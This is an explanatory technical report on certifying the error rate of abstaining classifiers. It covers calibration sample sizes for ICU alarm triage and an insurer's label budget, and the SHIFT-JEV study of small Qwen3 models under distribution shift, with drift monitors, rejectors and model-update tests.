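*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* estimates how many calibration alarms are needed to certify a system that suppresses false heart alarms. The limit applies to the share of suppressed alarms that were genuine, which corresponds to selective risk. The table gives the smallest calibration sample, counting all alarms, with which every run would obtain a certificate at 95% confidence. The first model was tested in 15 runs. The second, which uses a shorter recording and separates genuine from false alarms better, was tested in three.

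| Limit | First model, 885 candidates | First model, 59 candidates | Second model, 885 candidates | Second model, 59 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 5% | 4,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 500 |
| 2% | over 8,000 | over 8,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 1% | over 8,000 | never | over 8,000 | over 8,000 |

"Never" means that the observed risk was already above the limit, so no number of labels would help. At a 5% limit, the second model needed at most a quarter as many labels, partly because only three runs had to succeed. The 59 candidates were thresholds on the alarm probability. The 885 candidates combined these with thresholds on a second score for signal quality. Adding the second score brought no benefit and made the Bonferroni correction stricter.

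The same study compared running one corrected test on all the calibration data with selecting a policy on one half and testing it on the other. With 59 candidates and a 5% limit, the single test certified 14 of 15 runs and the split only 6. Bourigault and colleagues found the opposite for mathematical answers, probably because the two studies selected candidates differently. In the alarm study, a policy had to pass the corrected test on the first half before it could be tested on the second, so it had to pass two tests, each with half the data. The first test isn't needed to select a policy, because the second half alone provides the guarantee.

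An intermediate number of candidates worked best under that split. Testing 3 thresholds certified 1 of 15 runs, testing 30 certified 7, and testing the 885 combinations certified 1. A very small set may not include a threshold close to a good one, and the correction becomes too strict when there are too many candidates. Choosing the set of candidates on the first half certified 8 runs.

### Why the certificate needs fresh random examples

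Examples used to choose a model or a threshold are as unsuitable for a certificate as training examples, because the candidate that scores best on them usually does so partly by chance.

Li and Long measured this effect with random sets of 150 problems, the same as the number of summaries the insurer holds back. On each set, they picked the best of 25 ways of prompting and sampling GPT-4.1 mini, then used the same problems to compute an ordinary 95% upper bound on its error rate. The bound was below the error rate on the remaining problems in 22.5% of cases. With the method fixed in advance, this happened in 5.6% of cases on average. Choosing among just four methods raised the rate to 8.7%.

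In the alarm study, choosing the most lenient threshold with an observed risk of at most 5% led to a risk above 5% on new alarms in 10 of 15 runs. Using a Clopper–Pearson bound without correcting for the number of thresholds reduced this to 3 of 14 runs, and adding a Bonferroni correction reduced it to none.

Actively chosen examples fail for a different reason. They are not a random sample of the inputs the threshold accepts. Few of ASPEST's small-margin inputs would pass a strict threshold, and those that do are among the least certain accepted predictions. Their error rate may be much higher than the rate for all accepted predictions, or it may be lower because the selection misses confident mistakes.

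Weighting can correct for uneven selection if every summary had a known, nonzero chance of being chosen, but ASPEST gives most summaries no chance. Kuboyama's test for the winner on a fixed pool allows labels to be chosen in any order because it accounts for every possible value of the labels not yet read. Its result applies only to that pool.

The insurer should therefore draw its certification sample at random before it chooses any other summaries to label. If it drew the sample after ASPEST had removed the hard cases, the certificate would cover only the remaining backlog and not next month's summaries, which will include hard cases again.

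### Dividing 500 labels

The table below compares six ways to divide the labels. "Choice" is a separate set used to choose between the old classifier and a finetuned one, and to pick one threshold. The finetuned classifier corrects the old one's errors on 10% of summaries and makes new errors on 3%, so it is seven percentage points more accurate. The fifth column gives the chance that it scores higher than the old classifier on the choice set. The last column gives the chance of certifying, at 90% confidence, that the selective risk is at most 10%, if the threshold accepts two thirds of summaries and the true selective risk is 5%.

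| Training | Choice | Certificate | Errors by the old classifier in training set | Chance of choosing the better classifier | Chance of a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 100 | no test | none |
| 400 | 50 | 50 | 80 | 89% | 18% |
| 350 | 50 | 100 | 70 | 89% | 57% |
| 250 | 50 | 200 | 50 | 89% | 78% |
| 200 | 100 | 200 | 40 | 97% | 78% |
| 200 | 50 | 250 | 40 | 89% | 87% |

Fifty labels are enough to choose between classifiers that differ this much. If the finetuned one were only two points more accurate, fixing errors on 6% of summaries and introducing errors on 4%, it would score higher about 59% of the time with 50 labels and 68% with 100. Choosing the wrong classifier would then lower accuracy by only two points.

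Cross-validation can make the separate choice set unnecessary. As in AutoAdapt, the insurer trains each candidate on all but one fold of its training summaries and predicts the labels of the fold left out, repeating this for every fold. It uses these predictions to choose the method and the threshold, then retrains the chosen method on all the folds. The final model's scores may differ slightly from those used to set the threshold, so its coverage and risk may not be quite what the insurer expected. The certificate remains valid because the insurer tests the final model on summaries it didn't use for training or for choosing the method and threshold.

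Training labels also make a certificate more likely if they lower the selective risk. With 150 certification labels, lowering the risk from 5% to 4% raises the chance of a certificate from 62% to 79%, about as much as adding 50 certification labels would. Whether 50 more training labels would lower the risk that much depends on the learning curve. If training on 300 summaries gives nearly the same risk as training on 250, the extra 50 labels are better used for certification.

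A 5% limit is much harder to certify. If the true selective risk is 3%, the chance of certifying the limit is 19% with 150 certification labels and 43% with 200. An 80% chance would require between 450 and 500 accepted summaries, or about 700 labels for certification alone.

For a 10% limit, a sensible starting point is 300 labels for training and cross-validation and 200 for the certificate. An insurer that does not need a certificate could train on 400 or more and use the rest to check the threshold. An insurer that wants to test two thresholds on the 200 certification labels has to plan this in advance and halve the allowed failure probability for each. The number of errors allowed among about 133 accepted summaries then falls from eight to seven, and each threshold's chance of passing falls from 78% to 65%.

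Retraining on all 500 labels after the test would probably improve the model slightly, but the certificate applies only to the model and threshold that were tested. The insurer would need another random sample to certify the new model.

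## A complete example with small language models

The October 2026 study *SHIFT-JEV* covers the whole task, from diagnosis to certification, with one set of models. It uses two Qwen3 language models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, which choose among listed options. Both are small enough to finetune in about ten minutes on one graphics card.

The method for reading probabilities from the model comes from *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026). The prompt gives each option a number in brackets, and the program starts the model's answer with "Best answer: [". It then computes the model's probability for each number followed by a closing bracket, and rescales these values to sum to 1. Including the closing bracket distinguishes option 1 from the start of option 12. Numbering the options allows for all 77, more than the 26 that single letters could label.

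The source data came from four tasks: sorting news, judging the tone of film reviews, answering yes-or-no questions and answering science questions. The researchers used LoRA to finetune the smaller model on 2,000 source examples and the larger on 1,000. They fitted a temperature on 400 more and kept another 800 for calibration. They added 600 calibration examples from two outside datasets to represent shifts that a developer might foresee. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

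The same group designed the benchmark and the method. It also revised the method after earlier runs on this benchmark exposed two faults, which gives the method an advantage here.

### Accuracy and confidence in ten shifted settings

The table shows the models before finetuning. ECE is the expected calibration error.

| Setting | Smaller model: accuracy | ECE | Larger model: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
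| Source tasks | 73.3% | 0.18 | 91.1% | 0.08 |
| Banking requests, 77 intents | 18.4% | 0.47 | 55.4% | 0.40 |
| Financial tweets, 20 topics | 27.6% | 0.58 | 60.2% | 0.38 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43.4% | 0.35 | 71.0% | 0.26 |
| News, class frequencies differing up to 10-fold | 81.7% | 0.14 | 92.3% | 0.08 |
| News, class frequencies differing up to 100-fold | 78.0% | 0.19 | 86.3% | 0.13 |
| Assistant requests, half outside the listed intents | 68.0% | 0.19 | 86.8% | 0.12 |
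| Options in a different order | 70.6% | 0.20 | 92.6% | 0.08 |
| Options reworded | 70.6% | 0.21 | 89.5% | 0.10 |
| Near-duplicate wrong option added | 59.3% | 0.28 | 89.7% | 0.10 |
| Correct option removed | 0% | | 0% | |

The smaller model classified 18.4% of banking requests correctly. Its ECE was 0.47, so if it was overconfident at every confidence level, its MaxProb averaged about 66%. Much of the difficulty came from the number of intents to choose from. After finetuning on source data, the model got 81.2% of banking requests right with five intents, 62.0% with 20 and 18.6% with all 77.

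Current large models do far better on this task. In Li and Wagle's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.0%, and even the smaller Qwen3 model reached 60.5% after training on data that included intent classification. The error rates in this example are therefore a poor guide to those of stronger models.

Temperature scaling and finetuning on source data cut the average ECE over the first nine shifted settings from 0.289 to 0.087 for the smaller model and from 0.182 to 0.078 for the larger. Accuracy on banking requests barely changed, at 19.2% for the smaller model and 56.3% for the larger. The smaller model's confidence also ranked banking requests and tweets poorly, with 30% to 60% errors even among the 5% on which it was most confident. Because it classified only 19.2% of banking requests correctly, a perfect rejector with a 10% risk limit could accept only 21% of them, so this setting needs a better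 classifier.

### Detecting a shift in a stream of predictions

The researchers also tested monitors that need no labels. Each test stream began with 200 source inputs, followed by 200 inputs, of which a quarter, half or all came from a shifted setting.

One kind of monitor, called CUSUM, keeps a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − 0.5)

Here z_t is the number of standard deviations by which a signal for the newest input exceeds its average on source data. The signal can be low confidence, or the distance to the nearest source inputs, measured using the model's internal activations. The effect of a single odd input on the total soon fades, but a run of them pushes the total over the alarm level.

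Another monitor looks only at which classes the model predicts. It compares the counts in the last 50 predictions with the counts expected from source data:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Suppose the insurer's classifier usually sends 20 of every 50 letters to motor, 15 to home, 10 to travel and 5 to health. One week the counts are 10, 15, 10 and 15. Then χ² = 100/20 + 0 + 0 + 100/5 = 25. By chance alone, χ² would exceed 7.8 in only about 5% of such windows.

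The table gives the share of streams in which each monitor detected a complete shift, for the smaller and then the larger model.

| Monitor | New domain | New classes | Changed class frequencies | Changed options | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on MaxProb | 98%, 97% | 98%, 94% | 0%, 0% | 34%, 8% | 2%, 5% |
| CUSUM on distance | 97%, 98% | 98%, 98% | 0%, 0% | 1%, 0% | 6%, 5% |
| χ² on predicted classes | 97%, 94% | 94%, 98% | 95%, 99% | 70%, 64% | 6%, 10% |

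When only the class frequencies change, every input still resembles the source data and the model stays as confident as before, so confidence and distance cannot detect this shift. The χ² test detected it after about 36 inputs on average. When only half of the later inputs came from the shifted setting, the test still detected 80% and 86% of the changes.

The researchers had set the alarm levels by simulation, aiming for false alarms in at most 5% of streams. The χ² test exceeded that target. Even at 5% per stream, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 successive streams is 64%.

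Standard alarm levels can produce many more false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records that never changed. The population stability index, which compares histograms, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100, and on fewer than two days with 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, averaged less than one day of false alarms at every batch size. The insurer should therefore simulate its own monitor on unchanged letters, at the batch size it will use.

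A real shift may also do little harm. Iqbal and colleagues simulated moderate changes in class frequencies on other datasets and kept Jev's threshold fixed. Jev's selective risk rose only from 20.5% to 20.9% on financial sentiment and from 3.1% to 3.9% on question types. An alarm from a monitor that uses only unlabelled data is therefore a reason to label a new sample before changing anything.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, test for harm directly. A second model labels the many inputs that nobody has checked, and a few true labels correct for its mistakes. In the simplest version:

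estimated error = error against machine labels on unchecked inputs + (error against true labels − error against machine labels) on checked inputs

The monitor raises an alarm only when a lower bound on the average error since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original error by more than a chosen tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set limit, however long the monitor runs. Because the monitor averages error over the whole period, it would take longer to detect a sudden drop in accuracy after a long stretch of good performance.

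In *SHIFT-JEV*, an alarm switches the rejector to a stricter threshold. On exam questions, the switch cut the share of streams with a selective risk above 10% from 98% to 44% for the smaller model and from 100% to 84% for the larger. On assistant requests with new classes, however, the stricter threshold reduced the smaller model's coverage from 14% to 5% and raised its share of streams with a selective risk above 10% from 20% to 38%.

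### A learned rejector and MaxProb with the same certification

The learned rejector is the logistic regression described earlier. The researchers used half of the calibration data to fit it and propose thresholds, and the other half to certify a threshold with Learn-then-Test at 90% confidence. They certified a threshold for MaxProb in the same way.

The certificates cover only the mixture of source and outside data used for calibration. To check whether the thresholds worked beyond that mixture, the researchers ran 27 tests, applying them to nine shifted settings with each of three seeds. The table shows the results for a 10% limit, with coverage and selective risk averaged over the settings. The last row gives the results for the stricter of the two thresholds certified separately on source data and outside data.

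| Method | Smaller model: tests above limit | Coverage | Risk | Larger model: tests above limit | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 15 | 43.4% | 16.0% | 5 | 55.5% | 7.7% |
| Conformal sets with one class | 14 | 53.6% | 24.5% | 9 | 73.8% | 12.1% |
| Learned rejector | 5 | 37.9% | 6.4% | 3 | 55.8% | 4.8% |
| Learned rejector, stricter threshold | 3 | 35.0% | 5.2% | 2 | 52.0% | 3.6% |

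The learned rejector's advantage comes from where its threshold falls, probably because it takes the number of options into account. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), another study of Jev, helps explain why a MaxProb threshold transfers badly between tasks. It found that the other options on the list change the relative odds of any two options, even when they get almost no probability themselves. A typical change would move a probability of 0.70 to somewhere between 0.63 and 0.76. With 255 options, the range was about 0.46 to 0.86.

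The 27 tests are weaker evidence than 27 independent tests would be, because the three seeds share the same test items. On the smaller model, MaxProb exceeded the limit in five of the nine settings with every seed, while the learned rejector exceeded it in one or two, so the difference is at least consistent across seeds. On the larger model, the difference between 5 and 3 could easily be due to chance.

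The advantage also disappeared on models not finetuned for the task. On Phi-4-mini, a small model from another family, MaxProb stayed within the limit in all nine settings, while the learned rejector exceeded it in two. MaxProb also stayed within the limit in every setting on the original version of the larger Qwen3 model.

Neither score helps much when every option is wrong. With the correct option removed, the learned rejector declined to answer only 36% of the questions on the smaller model and 17% on the larger. The insurer would face the same problem with pet claims, and a "none of these" class would probably help more than a better threshold.

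### Why distance from familiar data made the rejector worse

When its features included distance from the source data, the rejector learned from only two outside datasets that the classifier is usually wrong on distant inputs. This is true for the banking requests but not for the assistant requests, which are distant but mostly easy. The pattern also fails for the exam questions, which resemble the source data but which the classifier often gets wrong with high confidence.

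Distance alone ranked errors about as well as chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.50. Adding it to the study's full rejector, whose inputs included signals about the format and consistency of answers, increased the number of tests above the limit. Across limits of 5%, 10% and 20%, the total rose from 16 to 20 on the smaller model and from 9 to 19 on the larger. Coverage also became erratic, averaging 27.5% on the smaller model at the 10% limit, with a standard deviation of 24 points between seeds.

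The researchers then took distance out of the score and used it to choose between two certified thresholds, applying the stricter one to inputs far from the source data. This changed little, because the threshold from the outside data was rarely the stricter one. Applying the stricter threshold to every input worked better, as the table shows. But the researchers found this rule only after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new data.

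### Zero violations at a 5% limit

At a 5% limit, the full rejector with thresholds certified on source data never exceeded the limit on either model, but it accepted none of the shifted inputs on the smaller model and only 1.4% on the larger. A rejector that accepts nothing makes no errors, so its violation count is informative only alongside its coverage.

The cause was the small certification sample of 400 source examples. Candidate thresholds accepted between 60 and 350 of them. By the Clopper–Pearson calculation, a threshold that accepts 60 examples can pass only if none are misclassified, and one that accepts 350 can pass only if at most 11 are. In four of the six runs, no threshold met this standard. In a fifth, the strictest threshold failed, which ended the fixed sequence before it reached later thresholds that would have passed.

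Adding the outside data gave 700 certification examples and made certificates easier to obtain. The simpler learned rejector then accepted 20% and 51% of the shifted inputs, but it exceeded the 5% limit in 4 and 7 of the 27 tests.

### Replay, anchoring and a test for each update

Rejection left nearly all banking requests unanswered, so the next step was to train on labels from the new settings. Batches arrived in a fixed order: banking requests, fresh source data as a control, financial tweets and assistant requests. Each batch had 300 training examples and 260 held-out ones, for a total of 560 labels, slightly more than the insurer's 500. Of the held-out examples, 80 were used to evaluate the update, 20 to check for later forgetting and 160 to certify a new threshold.

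The method has three parts:

1. **Replay.** The program stores 60 examples from each earlier setting. Half are ones the model got right by the smallest margin, and half are random. It mixes 90 stored examples into each batch of 300.
2. **Anchoring.** Training penalises changes from the previous model's probabilities, both for the words around the answer and for the options in stored examples. The first penalty has a weight of exp(−1.5s), where s measures the severity of the shift from 0 to 1. The weight falls from 1 to 0.22 as the shift grows, which leaves the model freer to change.
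3. **Update test.** The program counts the held-out examples that only the new model gets right, and those that only the old one does. It keeps the update if equally good models would produce such a lead less than 10% of the time, and if accuracy on stored examples falls by no more than five points. Otherwise it restores the old weights.

The program tests both a half-trained and a fully trained version, so the chance of accepting a useless update can reach 20%.

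Anchoring also preserves the model's ordinary writing. Finetuning on source data without anchoring gave about the same accuracy, but 85 of 100 written replies continued past the option number, compared with none when anchoring was used.

The next table shows one update of the smaller model on banking requests with different numbers of training labels, from a single seed.

| Training labels | Decision | Accuracy on banking | Accuracy on source tasks |
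|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | Refused | 18.2% | 79.0% |
| 150 | Accepted | 39.8% | 78.8% |
| 300 | Accepted | 46.8% | 78.5% |

There are 77 intent classes, so 75 labels cannot cover them all, while 300 give about four per class. The 18.2% is the old model's accuracy, so it doesn't measure how accurate the refused update would have been.

More labels would probably have raised accuracy further. Iqbal and colleagues found that 100 labels were enough for a finetuned Qwen3.5-4B to overtake Jev on two tasks with three classes. On tasks with 6, 64 and 150 classes, it needed somewhere between 500 and 2,500 labels.

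### A useful update refused

After all four batches, the researchers averaged accuracy over the source tasks and the three new settings.

| Method | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.5% | 79.9% |
| Full method without the update test | 69.3% | not tested |
| Finetuning with ordinary replay | 66.7% | 80.3% |
| Plain finetuning | 66.7% | 81.2% |

On the smaller model, the full method beat plain finetuning and ordinary replay with every seed. Removing replay had the largest effect, lowering the score by 4.8 points. Keeping the anchor weight fixed lowered it by 3.3 points, more than the 1.6 from removing the anchors altogether. A strong anchor may have limited how well the model adapted to large shifts, though these differences varied a lot between seeds. The update test added only 1.2 points on average and helped with two of the three seeds, but it rejected every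 update on the control batch, where there was nothing to gain.

On the larger model, the test rejected the update on financial tweets with all three seeds, although the update gained 2.5 to 7.5 points on the 80 held-out items. A gain of 7.5 points could mean that the update corrected 11 items and made 5 correct ones wrong. Two equally good models would produce a lead at least that large 10.5% of the time, which is slightly too often for the update to pass. The methods that did update reached 69% to 73% on the tweets, against 66% for the full method.

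A larger held-out set would have helped. Suppose an update corrects 12.5% of answers and breaks 7.5%, a true gain of five percentage points. By a standard approximation, the test would need about 360 held-out items to have an 80% chance of accepting the update. An insurer with 500 labels cannot spare that many, so it has to choose between missing small improvements and accepting some updates that don't help.

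*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured how often an update accepted on any validation gain brings no improvement on new data. Across five collections of datasets, this happened with 12.5% to 25.6% of accepted updates. The share was 38% to 64% when the validation gain was half a point or less, and at most 4% when it was above two points. Repeatedly accepting updates that bring no improvement can slowly make a model worse, an effect known as *bio-creep*.

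Sunaryono's own test divides the labels into three parts and evaluates each update on a part that was not used to choose it, so every label is used for both selection and evaluation. The test cut the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less, but used 1,800 labelled examples, or fewer on small datasets.

Strict tests can also prevent any learning. In *When Validation Stops Learning*, Ma and Wu (2026) simulated a robot that learns to push objects. With 2,000 trials per stage, a test that compared the old and new versions on the same trials accepted 31.6% of updates, while a cruder test accepted none. The robot still learned better by accepting every update and replaying old examples.

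### Thresholds after an update

An update changes the model's probabilities, so the old threshold no longer has a certificate. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) finetuned Llama-3 8B on a series of tasks and checked conformal sets that should contain the right answer 90% of the time. Replaying 5% of the old training data held the loss of accuracy to 1.7 points, but the share of sets containing the right answer still fell by 22.8 points. Recomputing the threshold for each task reduced the shortfall to 4.8 points with 50 held-out examples, 1.8 with 200 and 0.6 with 1,000.

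A limit on selective risk is harder to restore with so few labels, because only accepted examples count towards it. *SHIFT-JEV* certified new thresholds on 160 examples per setting, again for a 10% limit. The results are from one seed.

| Setting | Smaller model: coverage | Risk | Larger model: coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source tasks | 64.5% | 11.6% | 85.7% | 4.7% |
| Assistant requests | 44.5% | 4.5% | 67.0% | 3.5% |
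| Financial tweets | 1.2% | 40.0% | 7.3% | 27.3% |
| Banking requests | 0% | | 0% | |

The smaller model's 11.6% error rate on source tasks comes from about 30 errors in 258 accepted answers, so its true risk could still be below 10%. The tweets are a clearer failure because about 6 of the larger model's 22 accepted answers were wrong, and that many errors would occur only 2% of the time if the true risk were 10%.

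The tweets' own calibration examples probably did not certify these thresholds. A certificate at this limit requires at least 22 accepted examples with no errors, but 7.3% of 160 is only about 12. The method gives each input the threshold of the setting it most resembles, so the accepted tweets may have received a threshold meant for other inputs. The insurer can avoid this risk by choosing each document's threshold by its known origin.

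On banking requests, the updates had raised accuracy to 56% for the smaller model and 68% for the larger. A perfect rejector could then have accepted 62% and 76% of the requests within the 10% error limit, but the actual rejector still accepted none.
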